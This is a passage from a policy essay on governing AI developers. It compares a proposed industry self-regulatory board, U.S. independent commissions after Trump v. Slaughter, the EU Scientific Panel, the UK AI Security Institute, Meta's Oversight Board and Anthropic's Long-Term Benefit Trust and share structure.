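The administration was reportedly still considering an SRO on 3 September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the idea. But at the end of the month Trump signed the voluntary Accord, which creates no SRO. In early October Bessent called on the industry to police itself, and The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported that the Super Intelligence Force would examine what responsibility the federal government should have for AI. The task force's report, due in early 2027, could revive the plan. Compulsory membership would need a law, and since the Democrats won both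 houses of Congress in November, a bill would probably need support from both parties.

### Thomas's design for the board

Thomas describes the board in more detail than Google or Hassabis does. Under his proposal, developers would elect the industry governors together. He argues that giving each company its own seat would make it easier for companies to push for rules that hurt their rivals, and would make the board too large. With 20 developers, the board would need 22 independent members to give them a majority of two, for a total of 42. He accepts that the founding companies may each need a seat at first, as long as the law requires elections once membership passes a set number.

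Thomas also does not specify a voting method for the elections. If six developers each cast one vote for every open seat, any four that agree can fill every seat. FINRA's size classes partly prevent this among brokerages. A handful of developers is too few to divide into classes, so proportional voting would probably work better.

Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by only two or three. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, industry governors who vote together need one independent to tie a vote and two to win it. Thomas relies on the industry governors to disagree with each other, and on the selection process to produce independents who are hard to win over.

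Only the board could remove its members, whose staggered terms would last more than four years. Thomas considers this the design's best protection against political pressure, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He does not specify the majority or the grounds that removal would require. If a simple majority of the 22 members were enough, the industry governors could dismiss a critic with the help of two independents.

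The supervising agency could veto a new governor but would not have to confirm one, so it could not keep seats empty by doing nothing. Elsewhere in the article, however, Thomas lists confirming the board among the agency's functions, which would give it that power. Even with only a veto, a hostile administration could reject candidates until the board offered one the administration liked. Limiting the agency to two vetoes per seat, and requiring it to publish its reasons for each, would make this harder.

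Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The SEC knows how to oversee SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is also an option because it supervises the SRO for the power grid, although Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs.

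### Double approval on a board of 12 and 10

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would then need votes from both a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors.

Suppose one of the 12 independent governors has left. The successor needs approval from at least six of the 11 remaining independents and at least six of the ten industry governors. The table compares this rule with a simple majority of the 21 sitting governors for three invented candidates.

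| Candidate | Independents in favour (of 11) | Industry governors in favour (of 10) | Total | Simple majority | Double approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator known for critical reports on developers | 11 | 3 | 14 | Appointed | Rejected |
| Former executive of a developer | 4 | 10 | 14 | Appointed | Rejected |
| Retired university president with no known views on AI | 7 | 7 | 14 | Appointed | Appointed |

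All three candidates have the same number of supporters, but double approval selects the one to whom neither group strongly objects. Double approval does protect against capture, because a united industry would have to persuade six of the 11 independents to fill the seat with an ally, instead of the one it would need under a simple majority.

The drawback is that the rule tends to exclude people with a record. Thomas wants independent governors with political savvy and experience of adversarial oversight, and compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor. People like that have usually made enemies, and five hostile industry governors can keep such a candidate off the board. A university president might turn out to be a good governor, just as some judges with thin records turn out to be good judges, but neither group can know this when it votes.

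Filling several seats at once would help. The independents could accept the former executive in return for the investigator, and the board would gain two people who know the subject. But the groups would be trading seats to get their own favourites appointed, and each trade would make the label "independent" less meaningful.

Double approval can also produce deadlock, and Thomas does not provide a rule for what happens then. Suppose independents serve six-year terms and two leave each year. If the industry governors reject every replacement and the seats stay empty, the independent majority of 12 to 10 becomes a tie after one year and a minority of 8 to 10 after two. Developers would still fill the industry seats by election, so the industry could gain control of the board by blocking independent replacements.

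It would be safer to let departing independents stay until their successors arrive, as FINRA's elected governors generally can. But a group that liked the incumbents could then keep them by blocking every successor, so the board would also need a deadline. After six months, for instance, it could draw lots between the independents' first choice and the industry's, both from the nominating committee's list. Each group would have reason to compromise before the draw, and critics would occasionally get a seat.

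Deadlock is less likely if the industry governors do not vote together. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, and a company that already spends heavily on security may welcome a governor who would make others do the same. Developers are more likely to unite against a candidate who favours rules that are expensive for all of them.

### Choosing the first board

Double approval cannot produce the first independent governors. Developers could elect their ten governors on the first day, but no sitting independents would exist to give the second approval. If the law waived that approval, the industry would choose every independent by itself; otherwise, no independent could ever be appointed. A nominating committee with an independent majority could not exist yet either.

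Thomas suggests that Congress either name the first independent board members in the statute or set up a selection committee of industry, supervisor, civil-society and political representatives. Naming them would be quick, but congressional leaders would probably bargain over the list. A committee's choices would depend heavily on how many seats each group gets, which Thomas doesn't specify.

Mistakes in choosing the first governors would last. If two of the 12 original independents left each year, eight would still be on the board after two years, and they would have approved all four replacements. Only the board could remove governors, so Congress would have to change the law to correct a bad first slate. Shorter terms for the first governors would limit the damage.

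### A levy on computing power

Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers and users of openly available models would contribute whenever they ran models on American infrastructure. No single developer could threaten the SRO's budget by withholding its fee.

The costs look manageable. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so 200 would cost $200 million. If customers spent $400 billion a year on computing power, a levy of 0.05 per cent would cover this. The SRO would set its own budget with the supervisor's approval, and the law would set minimum and maximum levy rates. The minimum matters most for independence, because without it a supervisor could cut the SRO's funding after an unwelcome finding.

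Unlike the fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, the levy would also reach developers that rent computers from others. But Google trains models in its own data centres and also rents out computing power. The law would have to count the computing power that such a company uses itself, or the company would pay less than rivals that rent.

### Separating standards, tools and testing

Even a well-chosen board may stop putting the public first if the interests of its public members shift. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of this "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI.

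They would divide the work among separate institutions with separate funding:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body.
- Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The essay suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

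Suppose several popular models fail a cybersecurity test shortly before release. A body that writes the standard, runs the test and depends on industry funding could lower the pass mark and call this a technical correction. If another institution set the pass mark, the evaluators would have to report the failures or ask it to lower the mark, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. The company then couldn't quietly withdraw one while still providing the other. Evaluators such as METR and Redwood would also have less reason to worry about being invited back.

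Separating standard-setting from testing has drawbacks, because the people who write standards need to know what the tests can measure, and evaluators often discover that a standard makes no sense only when they try to apply it. Neutral funding would also have to come from Congress or from donors. Thomas considers congressional funding unstable, and donors have interests too. His SRO would keep both functions in one body, with the technical staff who write tests separate from the enforcement staff who run them. That is cheaper and faster, but both teams would answer to the same board.

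Nguyen and colleagues name suitable evaluators but don't explain who would appoint or replace them. Their plan would need some of the appointment and removal rules that Thomas has tried to write.

### Public supervision of a private regulator

Some critics doubt that a private body should hold this much power. PIABA quotes Hester Peirce, a former SEC commissioner, as saying that FINRA lacks accountability mechanisms comparable to those for government regulators. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, witnesses generally agreed that FINRA should stay independent but that the SEC should oversee it more closely, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). An investor advocate at the hearing called FINRA's current rule revision a path towards appeasing the industry.

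The Constitution also requires supervision. Courts generally do not let Congress give coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep final authority. The Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private regulator exercises public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve every rule, but he still expects the SRO to be faster because its experts would draft the rules. The supervisor could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes, to stop a politicised agency from taking over.

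He also concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay limits. But he argues that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs. This is a good argument about hiring, but it also applies to the supervisor, CAISI. If CAISI could not afford people who understood the SRO's tests, it would struggle to judge whether a proposed rule was too weak, and developers would have little reason to fear that CAISI would write a better one.

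## Experts and commissioners appointed by governments

For more than a century, Congress limited presidents' control over the officials who regulate industry by giving the work to independent commissions. Commissioners could vote against a president's wishes because the president could not easily dismiss them. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most of these commissions, and the ruling would apply to nearly any federal commission with power over AI developers.

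The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to prevent unfair competition. The FTC had the classic design:

- Five commissioners share its powers.
- They serve staggered seven-year terms.
- No more than three may belong to the same political party.
- Until the ruling, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

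The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Elected politicians therefore still choose the members, but the design limits how quickly they can replace them.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

The seven members of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve much longer terms of 14 years each. If the terms are evenly spaced, one ends every two years, so a president fills two seats in a four-year term and needs two full terms to fill a majority of four.

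| Design | A seat opens every | Seats filled in four years | Years to appoint a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven members, 14-year terms | 2 years | 2 | 8 |
| Five members, seven-year terms | 1.4 years | 2 or 3 | 4.2 |
| Seven members, seven-year terms | 1 year | 4 | 4 |

The last row, an invented case, shows that staggering gives little protection if the terms are short, because a single-term president could still appoint a majority of the seven. Early departures also let a president fill seats faster. If two governors of the central bank resigned early, a president could fill four seats in four years.

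These figures apply only if the president has to wait for a vacancy. If he can remove members at will, he can dismiss all seven on his first day, then either leave the seats empty or fill them as fast as the Senate confirms his nominees.

### Humphrey's Executor

In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican on the FTC, without alleging inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Humphrey died the following year, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary, according to Teaching American History's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

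Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In Humphrey's case it limited that rule to purely executive officers. It reasoned that FTC commissioners filled in the details of a law written by Congress and also assisted the courts, functions it called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress could require people who did such work to act independently of the president, and could therefore restrict his power to remove them. The Court added a practical reason for this restriction, that nobody can count on an official to resist someone who can dismiss him at will.

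The executor's lawyer, William Donovan, told the Court why Congress had wanted a commission. Before 1914, a Commissioner of Corporations investigated businesses and reported to the president. Donovan said the FTC Act's drafters thought presidential domination had made that office ineffective, and meant to take its investigations away from both the president and the Secretary of Commerce. He was arguing for a client, but his history is relevant to AI because the federal government's AI testers now work in the Commerce Department.

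Humphrey's own record was a weak argument for protecting commissioners. In a concurring opinion in the 2026 case, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a historian's account of Humphrey's close connections with lumber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation. The rule that protected a commissioner from removal by the president would have protected him equally if he had favoured the industry.

### Trump v. Slaughter

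In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of misconduct but told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight independent agencies challenged such dismissals in court.

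On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts argued as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who needs officers to help him carry out the laws.
2. Those officers use the president's power, so he must be able to remove the ones he no longer trusts. Roberts relied here on *Myers* and on a debate of 1789, in which the first Congress recognised the president's power to remove the heads of departments.
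3. The FTC issues rules with the force of law, judges cases and sues companies. All of this is executive work.
4. The 1935 ruling rested on the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power. Later cases had already abandoned that idea, and the Court now overruled whatever was left of the decision.

Roberts also doubted that independent commissions were ever very independent. In his view, an agency that escapes the president's control often becomes more subservient to Congress, and voters can no longer tell whom to blame for its mistakes. This argument is strong when applied to a commission that could block the release of a model used by millions of people. It is weaker for a reviewer who only reports what a model can do, because letting the president dismiss the author of an unwelcome report does not make voters better informed.

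Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to settle the causes for removal by legislation. She wrote that they had built dozens of agencies over 90 years in reliance on the 1935 ruling. She also explained why the other parts of the classic design depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can get round a party-balance rule by dismissing every member of the other party, cut long terms short, and even reduce a commission to its chair. Her example was the FTC, which Trump's dismissals left with two Republicans and no Democrats. It still had only two members when the Court ruled.

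### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs until 2038. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, saying she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted, by five to four, that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve was heir to the national bank that the first Congress chartered in 1791, and to that bank's successor. The 1791 bank's directors answered to private shareholders because Alexander Hamilton feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit.

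Cook won on the narrower ground that a governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, none of which Trump had given her. The ruling keeps her in office while her lawsuit continues, but it does not finally decide whether he had good cause to remove her.

The Court said that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. It reasoned that a looser standard would put pressure on governors when they decided what to say and how to vote. But it did not fully define the term, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that this leaves Trump free to try again.

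Sotomayor agreed that monetary policy needs protection from politics but saw no reason to protect only monetary policy. She asked how closely an agency would have to resemble the early banks to qualify for the majority's exception, and what would happen if Congress gave the central bank new functions. Supporters of an AI commission could argue that the public will not trust its findings if a president can influence them, much as Hamilton argued about the bank. But the majority's exception depends on history, and AI commissions, unlike national banks, do not date back to 1791.

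### What Congress could still build

Congress could create a seven-member commission with the power to block dangerous models, whose members serve 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. Courts would almost certainly strike down the removal protection, because deciding which products a law allows on the market is executive work. They would probably leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court has usually done in such cases. The president would then control a commission that could block any developer's product.

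Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about this problem in existing agencies. Congress gave them great powers when it thought they would be independent, and the president can veto any bill that takes those powers back. When creating a new commission, Congress could specify that its power to block models ends if a court strikes down the removal protection. That would prevent a president from inheriting the power, but nobody could then block a dangerous model.

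Congress could instead limit the commission to testing models and reporting what it finds. The majority did not decide how far the president's removal power reaches. It noted that some powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress to legislate, and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it carry out its own functions. Members of a commission that reported to Congress might therefore keep their protection from removal.

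It is uncertain how much such a commission could demand from developers. Asking for documents to inform a new law is probably safe, but fining a developer for refusing to hand them over looks much more like enforcement. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies now likely to come under the president's control. A board that investigated AI incidents would do similar work. The majority did not discuss the chemical board, so the question may stay open until another president dismisses an investigator.

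American law therefore makes Congress choose, at least roughly, between a commission that can compel developers and one whose members are safe from dismissal. (Thomas's self-regulatory board is an attempt to have both by making the board private.)

Some weaker safeguards would remain. The law could require the commission to publish its findings when it sends them to the president, so that he could not suppress a finished report by dismissing the commissioners. It could also require the commission's approval before a model is released. A president who dismissed every member would then halt all new releases, and developers would press him to fill the seats. If models could instead be released unless the commission objected, dismissing everyone would leave developers free to release whatever they liked. But a president could defeat either rule by keeping three compliant members in office.

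### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department

The US government has already restricted AI models without a commission, by imposing export controls on Anthropic and pressuring OpenAI. The Commerce Department imposed the controls in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, according to Thomas. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

The episode shows that the government can act against a developer very quickly, which would matter in an emergency. But informal negotiations do not produce a ruling that a court can review or that another developer can rely on. Outsiders could not tell from the result whether Anthropic had fixed a danger, officials had decided the danger was smaller than they had thought, or the company had offered something unrelated to safety. An honest official and one retaliating for political reasons could both impose and lift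 a restriction this way.

A review body that tested the model and published its findings would have made the two cases easier to tell apart. The obvious candidate was CAISI, the government's AI testing office, but it belongs to the department that imposed the restriction. If its testers had found Fable 5 no more dangerous than models already on sale, they would have had to contradict their own department in public. They would also have to contradict it if they found a serious danger after the department had lifted its controls.

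CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate. Thomas would keep CAISI's work on standards, international coordination and the assessment of foreign models at the institute, and make the part that tests frontier models a separate supervisor elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He accepts that the department has traditionally promoted industry, but argues that after *Slaughter* any federal supervisor will follow the party in power, so formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one body over another.

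He is right that moving CAISI would not protect its leaders from dismissal, but it could change the pressures they face every day. A department that exists to help American companies sell their products has a reason to want good news about them, no matter who is president.

The technical staff may also lose protection from dismissal. Most testers are ordinary federal employees, whom the president has not been able to dismiss at will. Sotomayor warned that little in the majority's reasoning would keep it from applying to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, the ABA Journal reported. The Court has not decided whether its reasoning extends to these employees, but the opinion gives testers some reason to be careful about what they put in their reports.

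### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Union has separated expert advice from enforcement. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. (The Commission is the EU's executive.)

The Commission invited experts to apply, and hundreds did. But its rules for the panel needed the approval of the member states, which used this to obtain national quotas, according to Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, wrote before the Commission had chosen anyone. Verik's *The Panel That Was Named* (2026) reports that it appointed sixty experts on 1 June 2026 under these limits:

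- At least 80 per cent, or 48 of the 60, must come from the EU or four associated countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).
- No country may have more than three experts.
- The panel must be balanced by gender.

Each of the 27 member states was also supposed to get at least one seat, as long as it had a qualified candidate and the panel still covered all the necessary fields. If every state filled its seat, 27 seats would be allocated by country, however strong the other applicants were. Only 12 seats are open to experts from the rest of the world, including the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

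Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models, and he wanted the Commission to use the exception freely. He preferred people who had tested such models from outside the companies, including researchers in their twenties and thirties who would do the work themselves. His worry is reasonable, but the quotas have one advantage for independence, since a government that wanted to protect its own AI industry could fill at most three of the sixty seats with sympathetic experts. The United Nations' panel on AI has to balance many more countries.

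The AI Act requires the experts to be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one, and publish a declaration of their interests. Zenner argued that research grants or testing contracts from industry need not disqualify an individual if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That works when all sixty members vote, but less well if three specialists examine a particular model and the rest rely on them, because the ties of those three then matter most. The panel could let experts with past industry contracts serve but bar them from reviewing any model made by a company that had paid them.

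The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model falls into the Act's systemic-risk category, which carries extra duties. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to do any of this.

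That division suits a panel of part-time scientists, who are unelected and would find it hard to defend a ban in court. But an alert could arrive at a bad moment for the Commission, such as during trade talks with Washington. Verik regards the panel as a real advance but lists as an open question whether outsiders will be able to examine the panel's output. If the Commission had to publish each alert within a few months, with business secrets removed and its own answer attached, it would find inconvenient alerts much harder to ignore.

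The panel's terms are the weakest part of its design. Members serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms. All sixty started together, so their terms all end in mid-2028, when the Commission could replace the entire panel without dismissing anyone. An expert who hopes to stay has a reason not to embarrass the Commission. Vannutelli found signs of a similar effect among Italian auditors whose councils could reappoint them.

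Staggered four-year terms without renewal would fix both problems. If 15 terms ended each year, the Commission would need three years to appoint a majority. But working researchers may not want to commit for four years, and some of what they know about AI in the first year will be out of date by the fourth.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government tests models through the AI Security Institute, which is part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute can examine any model sold to the public, but it generally needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release or with its safeguards switched off. It has no legal power to demand access or delay a release.

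Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, and ministers do not normally hire or dismiss individual officials, so its testers have more protection from ministers than their American counterparts may soon have from the president. But ministers control the institute's budget and remit. In February 2025, without needing a new law, they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would concentrate on security rather than on matters such as bias. A few months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also without needing a new law.

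The institute therefore has to keep both developers and ministers content. Like METR, it may get less access if it offends a developer. If it offends ministers, they can give it other work. A law requiring developers to admit the institute's testers would solve the access problem but make its dependence on ministers more serious, because they would then control a reviewer that no company could refuse. Parliament could limit that risk by giving the institute a multi-year budget, a director with a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's approval.

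## Boards and trusts set up by the company itself

A company can also give some of its power to an outside body and make the transfer hard to reverse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this in 2019 for disputes over what people may post, and Anthropic did it in 2023 for seats on its board of directors. Both companies chose the first members and then let them choose their successors.

### How Meta's Oversight Board gets its members

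The Oversight Board hears appeals from people who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or to leave one up. Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020) explains that the company chose four co-chairs, who then worked with it to select 16 more members. Meta therefore took part in choosing all 20.

The Oversight Board now recruits its own members. Under its bylaws (2025), a committee of members interviews candidates and the full Board votes on each one. The trustees of a separate trust then appoint or reject those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and their terms renew automatically if they have done the work in their contract. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct. Under the Board's charter (2023), they may not remove anyone over a content decision.

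These rules protect members far better than a contract protects an embedded evaluator, because a member who decides against Meta does not need Meta's goodwill to keep their seat.

The nine-year limit also means that the last of the original 20 must leave by 2029. But a group that picks its own successors may keep picking similar people, and nobody outside the group can correct this. A founding member, herself a lawyer, writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the Board still needs fewer lawyers and more people from beyond North America and Europe, although it has controlled its own recruitment for years.

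### The trust that pays the Board

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Facebook announced an initial commitment of $130 million in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Under the Board's trust agreement (2025), Meta cannot take the money back, but it has no general duty to add more. The bylaws let Meta decide on future funding after reading the trust's annual reports.

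In May 2026, Meta added enough funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028 but did not disclose the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The term of a member who joined in December 2026 would outlast that funding by about a year. Meta can't cut the Board's pay over one unwelcome ruling, but it could let the Board's funding run out.

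Meta also selects the trustees, who approve the Oversight Board's choice of members. The Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six trustees, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Their chair, Stephen Neal, is also a director of Nvidia, which sells chips to Meta. This would be a serious conflict of interest in a trust that oversaw an AI developer, though it hardly matters in a dispute over a Facebook post.

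### What binds Meta, and who sets the scope

If the Board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has seven days to comply, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical and operational capacity. In one recent case, the Board made Meta restore a video by the Taiwanese authorities that warned people about scams.

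The Board's policy recommendations are only advice. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject them. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That would be about 225 or more, a respectable number for advice that Meta was free to reject. But the figure combines full and partial adoption, and it does not show how often Meta accepted expensive recommendations.

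The Board cannot review content on some services, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Marketplace listings. Meta can also refuse to give the Board additional information for legal, privacy or safety reasons, or if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need it. The Board judges posts by Meta's own content policies and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

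The table shows who can change these arrangements. The trustees appear under the bylaws because they also manage the company that runs the Board.

| Text | Who can change it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | A majority of the trustees | Meta and a majority of the Board |
| Trust agreement | The trustees | Meta |
| Bylaws on members and casework | Two-thirds of the Board | The trustees; also Meta, for the rules on reviewing cases |
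| Bylaws on scope, funding and information | Meta, after consulting the Board | The trustees; also two-thirds of the Board, if the change would take away an authority it already has |

The last row matters most for the Board's independence. Meta can't withdraw a power from the Board without the Board's consent, so it can't take away existing jurisdiction in response to a ruling it dislikes. But the Board can't extend its jurisdiction by itself, even if it thinks an excluded service badly needs review.

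### The end of fact-checking

In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These changes probably affected more posts than all of the Board's rulings combined. The Board could not stop or delay them because its binding power covers only decisions about particular content, not changes to policy.

The bylaws had promised that people would eventually be able to appeal when a fact-checker rated their post false. The June 2025 version still listed that appeal as a future option, and by then Meta had abandoned its American fact-checking programme.

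The founding member who wrote for Just Security denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the Board had flagged human rights risks in Meta's plan to expand Community Notes, the user-written replacement for fact-checks, worldwide. Members' freedom to criticise the company has some value, but when Meta wrote the charter, it kept the power to decide on such changes for itself.

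### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and does not review models or decide cases. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company added a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By July 2026, directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board.

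Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been appointed. The company has no vote, but it can raise objections before an appointment.

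Trustees serve one-year terms. A trustee who falls out with the others could lose the seat within months, whereas a member of Meta's Oversight Board who does the work can expect to stay for nine years. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who knows or does too little. The risk is that the other trustees will find the one who pushes hardest against the company's plans difficult, and replace that person too.

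Under the 2023 design, Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Trustees probably depend on directors, staff and outside reviewers such as METR for information about whether a new model is dangerous, since notice of a merger, for example, would not help them judge this.

The trust also has no veto over individual decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Trustees could advise against such a change, or later replace directors who had supported it, but not block it. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do so.

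Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to fix mistakes. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that the public could not read the trust agreement and that few people understood the stockholders' power to override the trustees.

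### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company now has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. The table combines NDTV Profit's account of the filing with the one in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

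| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share; together, 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which also elects the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
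| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | No general vote |

Each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The new structure protects both the trust and the founders from outside investors, but it may not protect the trust from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Needing the employees' support is a real hurdle for the founders, and many employees may care about the mission more than investors do. But employees often own stock in their employers, so they could lose a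 lot of money if the trust slowed the company down.

The trust's majority on the board may also be weaker than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust alone elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. HeadTopics summarises an Associated Press report and slightly misstates the founders' share of the vote, so its other details may also be inaccurate.

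If the summary is accurate, the trust can fill only three of seven seats without anyone's permission. If its three directors wanted to delay a model and three others wanted to release it, the seventh would decide. If that director sided with management, the trust could not install a replacement until the nominating committee agreed.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, is to sit on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this work, but it exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive to help decide who fills board seats.

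The balance of power will shift as the founders leave. Once most have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, though he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. (The White House Accord also requires an independent board committee to oversee safety.) Both committee members have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they will need reliable outside reports.

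Nobody has yet seen the trust resist the company when a lot of money was at stake. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The trustees own no shares, but most of the people around them do and could lose money if that happens.

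### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

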